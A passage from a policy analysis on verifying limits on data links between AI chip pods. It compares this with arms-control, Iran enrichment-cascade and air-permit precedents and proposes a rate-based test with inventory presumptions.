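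The comparison with bombers fails in three respects. A satellite can photograph a bomber on a runway, but not a fiber under a floor. A technician can undo a change to the links between chips in a minute by plugging in a cable, while turning a tanker back into a bomber presumably takes weeks in a workshop. Classifying aircraft one by one makes sense because a bomber can carry out its mission alone, but no single chip of any type can train a large model.

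SALT II is also weak evidence that such a test works in practice. Neither country ratified it, so the six-month deadline for the tankers never took effect. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, both sides still honored its terms until 1986.

### Pipes in Iran's enrichment plants

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contains something much closer to a wiring rule. A single centrifuge raises the share of the useful isotope in uranium only slightly, so an enrichment plant pipes many of them together into a cascade, and the gas passes from one stage to the next. The deal's *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), limited Iran's main plant at Natanz to 5,060 first-generation centrifuges in no more than 30 cascades for ten years. Iran had to remove the other centrifuges, along with the pipes, valves and electrical equipment that served them,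 and store everything under continuous IAEA monitoring.

At Fordow, an underground plant, four cascades could keep all their equipment except the pipework that enabled "crossover tandem connections", which would let one cascade feed its product into another. This pipework is the nearest physical counterpart to a cable between two pods, since Iran left each cascade intact but removed the means of combining it with its neighbors.

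The annex also sets out several degrees of disablement. Iran would put some cascades in an idle state and dismantle others. In one research cascade, it would take out the rotors and inject epoxy resin into the pipes. In two others, it would weld the pipes so that the enriched and depleted gas recombined and nobody could draw off the product. An AI rule could use a similar scale, from a port switched off in software to one filled with resin.

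Besides removing all this pipework, the deal capped enrichment at 3.67% and banned nuclear material from Fordow for 15 years, and it let IAEA inspectors visit Fordow daily. One reason is that an operator could move uranium between cascades without connecting pipes, by filling a cylinder from one cascade, carrying it across the room and feeding it into the next.

The comparison with chips fails here because that second route is easier to police for uranium than for data. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the total with the records, so they would notice a missing cylinder. An owner can copy data and still have the original, so an inventory check wouldn't reveal the copying. Inspectors of a data center would therefore have to watch the routes far more closely.

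Removal was also reversible. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, before the deal took effect in January 2016. But Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* notes that about 11,000 machines from Natanz stayed in storage at the same site. Reinstalling them would take time, and monitoring was meant to warn other governments. Network cables that had been unplugged and stored on site could be reconnected much faster, so a regulator would have much less warning.

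### A plant's potential to emit

US air pollution law comes closest to defining a capability rule. A company needs a permit before it builds a large new source of pollution, and the source's size is measured by what it *could* emit. The eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the online text of the federal rule, sets the threshold at 250 tons of a pollutant per year, or 100 tons in listed industries such as steel and cement. A plant's "potential to emit" is the most it could release under its physical and operational design. Restrictions such as filters or shorter operating hours lower this figure only if the federal government can enforce them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Potential to Emit* also accepts restrictions that a state or local agency can enforce in law and in practice.

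The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at first calculated a plant's potential emissions as if it had no filters, much as a port rule leaves out everything outside the chip. In 1979 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to take a plant's control equipment into account. In 1987 a federal judge refused to count permit limits that held Louisiana-Pacific, a maker of wood products, to 78 tons of carbon monoxide and 101.5 tons of volatile organic compounds a year. Under that ruling, which EPA (2015) reproduces in part, limits on operating hours or on the material a plant burns or produces count, but "blanket restrictions on actual emissions" do not.

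The judge's main reason was verification. Officials can check a plant's hours and fuel use against its purchasing and accounting records, but they would find it virtually impossible to check a bare claim about its emissions. John Seitz, then a senior EPA official, built this reasoning into national guidance in 1989. If a permit sets no limit on hours or output, the emissions calculation assumes that the plant runs at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year. There were two narrow exceptions. An emission limit could count where the control equipment was hard to inspect, if the plant ran a continuous monitor and kept the data, and for some painting and coating operations that calculated their emissions daily.

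In a rule on chips, a promise to stay below the traffic alarm that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested would count as a blanket restriction. Removing the pod's network cards would lower its capability, and so would installing a traffic shaper that only the regulator can adjust. A meter that signs its readings and that the owner can't bypass would be equivalent to the continuous monitor, and could justify the same narrow exception.

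Seitz also dealt with owners who accept a limit they don't intend to keep. In the guidance's example, a company proposes a 12.5-megawatt generating unit and accepts a permit for 240 hours a year, although it has designed the unit to run around the clock. EPA would regard the permit as a sham and void from the start. Investigators would look for evidence such as a loan application that assumes more hours than the permit allows. A developer who lays fiber between two halls, buys the network cards and then promises to leave them unused would raise the same suspicion. Purchase orders and financing documents could therefore help a regulator even when it can't see the cables.

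Data centers already deal with this system because of their backup generators. These run only when the power fails, so EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, a guide the agency updated in October 2026, gives a default of 500 hours a year instead of 8,760. The default is a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the owner or the permitting authority can argue for another figure, for instance from records of local power cuts.

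Pollution law is a poor guide in other respects. Fuel purchases leave invoices, but a company isn't billed for the data it moves between its own halls. The federal rule also counts several buildings as one source only if they are adjacent, under common control and in the same industry. Oil and gas sites count as adjacent if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment. A rule on chips couldn't rely on distance like this, because Google has trained one model across four regions of the United States. And a plant that exceeds the threshold has to go through a permit review, whereas a pod that exceeds a limit under a ban is illegal. A regulator can therefore more easily justify generous worst-case assumptions for the plant than for the pod.

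The same federal rule has a useful fallback for cases where officials can't feasibly measure a plant's emissions. Instead of limiting the rate, they may prescribe a design, a piece of equipment or a way of working.

### The rate as the test, the hardware as evidence

These precedents suggest a combined rule. The legal test would be whether a pod is able to exchange data with the outside at more than a stated rate, counting all paths together. The regulator would treat cables and ports as evidence and revise the rate on a fixed schedule. This design is an inference from the precedents and from how proof works for data rates, and none of these governments has passed it as law.

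Because a transfer test can establish only a minimum rate and an inventory only a maximum, the verifier could reach these findings:

| What the verifier has | Finding | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine transfer out of the pod above the limit | Breach | Proof that the test was faulty |
| A complete list of connections that add up to less than the limit | Compliance | An unlisted connection, or one faster than its rating |
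| A complete list that adds up to more than the limit, but no fast transfer | Presumed breach | A slower device on every route that the owner can't bypass or reset |
| An incomplete list | Presumed breach | The missing part of the list |

The presumptions put the burden on the owner, who knows the layout of the building and can change it. They also spare the regulator from proving that an idle cable would have worked.

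Recent AI rules already use presumptions of this kind. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, as Ansari describes. The American chip rule of October 2023 has a similar provision. CSET explains that a chip factory must investigate further if a customer's design will go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Those features don't prove that the chip is restricted, and the customer can still clear up the suspicion.

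If a rule sets a presumption, someone must decide whether the owner has rebutted it. Inside one country, an agency can decide, and the owner can appeal to the courts. Rival governments may have no court that both accept. SALT II left such questions to a standing commission of the two sides, and the Iran deal set up a joint commission of all the parties. Neither kind of body can force a decision on a government that has stopped cooperating, but a presumption against the owner would at least prevent that government from winning the argument by withholding information.

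The AI Act allows the European Union to update its computing threshold but sets no timetable for doing so. Ansari notes that the Act also contains no automatic formula, while the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations and reviewing it periodically. The Biden administration believed that its chip rules would need annual updates, according to CSET.

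An annual review of a data rate limit could start from two published measurements: the rate that a pod of the permitted size needs for running models, and the lowest rate at which anyone has shown that pods can train a good model together. The limit should fall between them. If the second figure falls below the first, no limit will allow pods to run models while preventing them from training one together, and the regulator will have to look at what the chips are computing. Publishing both figures would also give owners warning of a change. If the boundary device had a setting that the regulator could change, owners could adapt cheaply because they wouldn't have to replace any cables.

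The combined rule costs more to run than the others because it requires inspections, technical staff to take the measurements and a procedure for disputes. Inspectors would also be no better at finding a well-hidden cable than they would be under a wiring rule. A country that only wants to control exports would get little for the extra expense, because it can't inspect the buildings. It would do better to set a port or processing limit and acknowledge how little that limit reveals about clusters.

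### Four cases

Suppose an owner has agreed to keep pods of 128 H100s separate. The wiring rule forbids any link between chips in different pods. The port rule uses the 2022 US limit, a total of 600 GB/s per chip counting both directions. The capability rule and the combined rule use a limit of 1 megabit per second for each pod. No court or agency has ruled on these cases, so the answers are deduced from the definitions.

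| Case | Wiring rule | Port rule | Capability rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cable joins two chips in different pods, but the owner has disabled it | Breach | Breach | Depends on who can enable it | Presumed breach |
| Two pods share a fast switch | No breach | Breach | Breach | Presumed breach, or proven by a test |
| Two pods have 128 connections of 1 GB/s each | Depends on where the cables end | Breach | Breach | Presumed breach, or proven by a test |
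| A pod runs finished models, with fast links inside and a slow one to the outside | No breach | Breach | No breach | No breach, given a complete list |

The port rule treats all four arrangements the same because they use the same chips. An H100 has 1,028 GB/s of port capacity, so all four are illegal. With H800s, which have 528 GB/s, all four would be legal. A port rule can keep chips out of a country, but it can't allow some arrangements of the same chips and ban others.

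The disabled cable is the hardest case for a capability rule. If the owner turned off the ports in software and can turn them back on in a minute, then for a regulator's purposes the pods can exchange data quickly. The American rule of 2022 took this view of chips "programmable to have" a higher transfer rate. If only the manufacturer can reactivate the ports, the case resembles a supercomputer that shipped with some of its speed locked, which the 2006 export guide rated at the speed available with the lock in place. Under the combined rule, the owner could rebut the presumption by proving that such a lock exists, or could remove the cable. The wiring rule avoids this inquiry, which is an advantage when the cable serves no purpose.

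The wiring rule fails completely with the shared switch because no link runs between chips in different pods. If every chip has a 50 GB/s network card, each pod can send the other 6,400 GB/s, about 50 million times the limit. Under the combined rule, the network cards on the list of connections are enough for a presumption, and a transfer test would settle the matter in seconds.

The slow connections show why a wiring rule must be worded carefully. They breach the rule if their cables run directly from chip to chip, but not if the cables run between network cards, because a processor then sits between each cable and its chip. Closing this gap but exempting slow links would create another. Each connection carries half of the 2.0 GB/s at which American controls on connecting equipment begin, yet together they carry nearly enough for ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B. Only a rule that adds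 up the rates of all the connections in the pod would cover this case because of how much they carry together.

The pod that runs finished models passes the capability test because the limit applies at its boundary. A limit on each pair of chips would forbid it, along with nearly every other modern AI server. But passing the test doesn't show that the owner is only running models. The same 128 chips could train a smaller model without sending anything outside the pod, and an inspector would see the same cables, ports and data rates.
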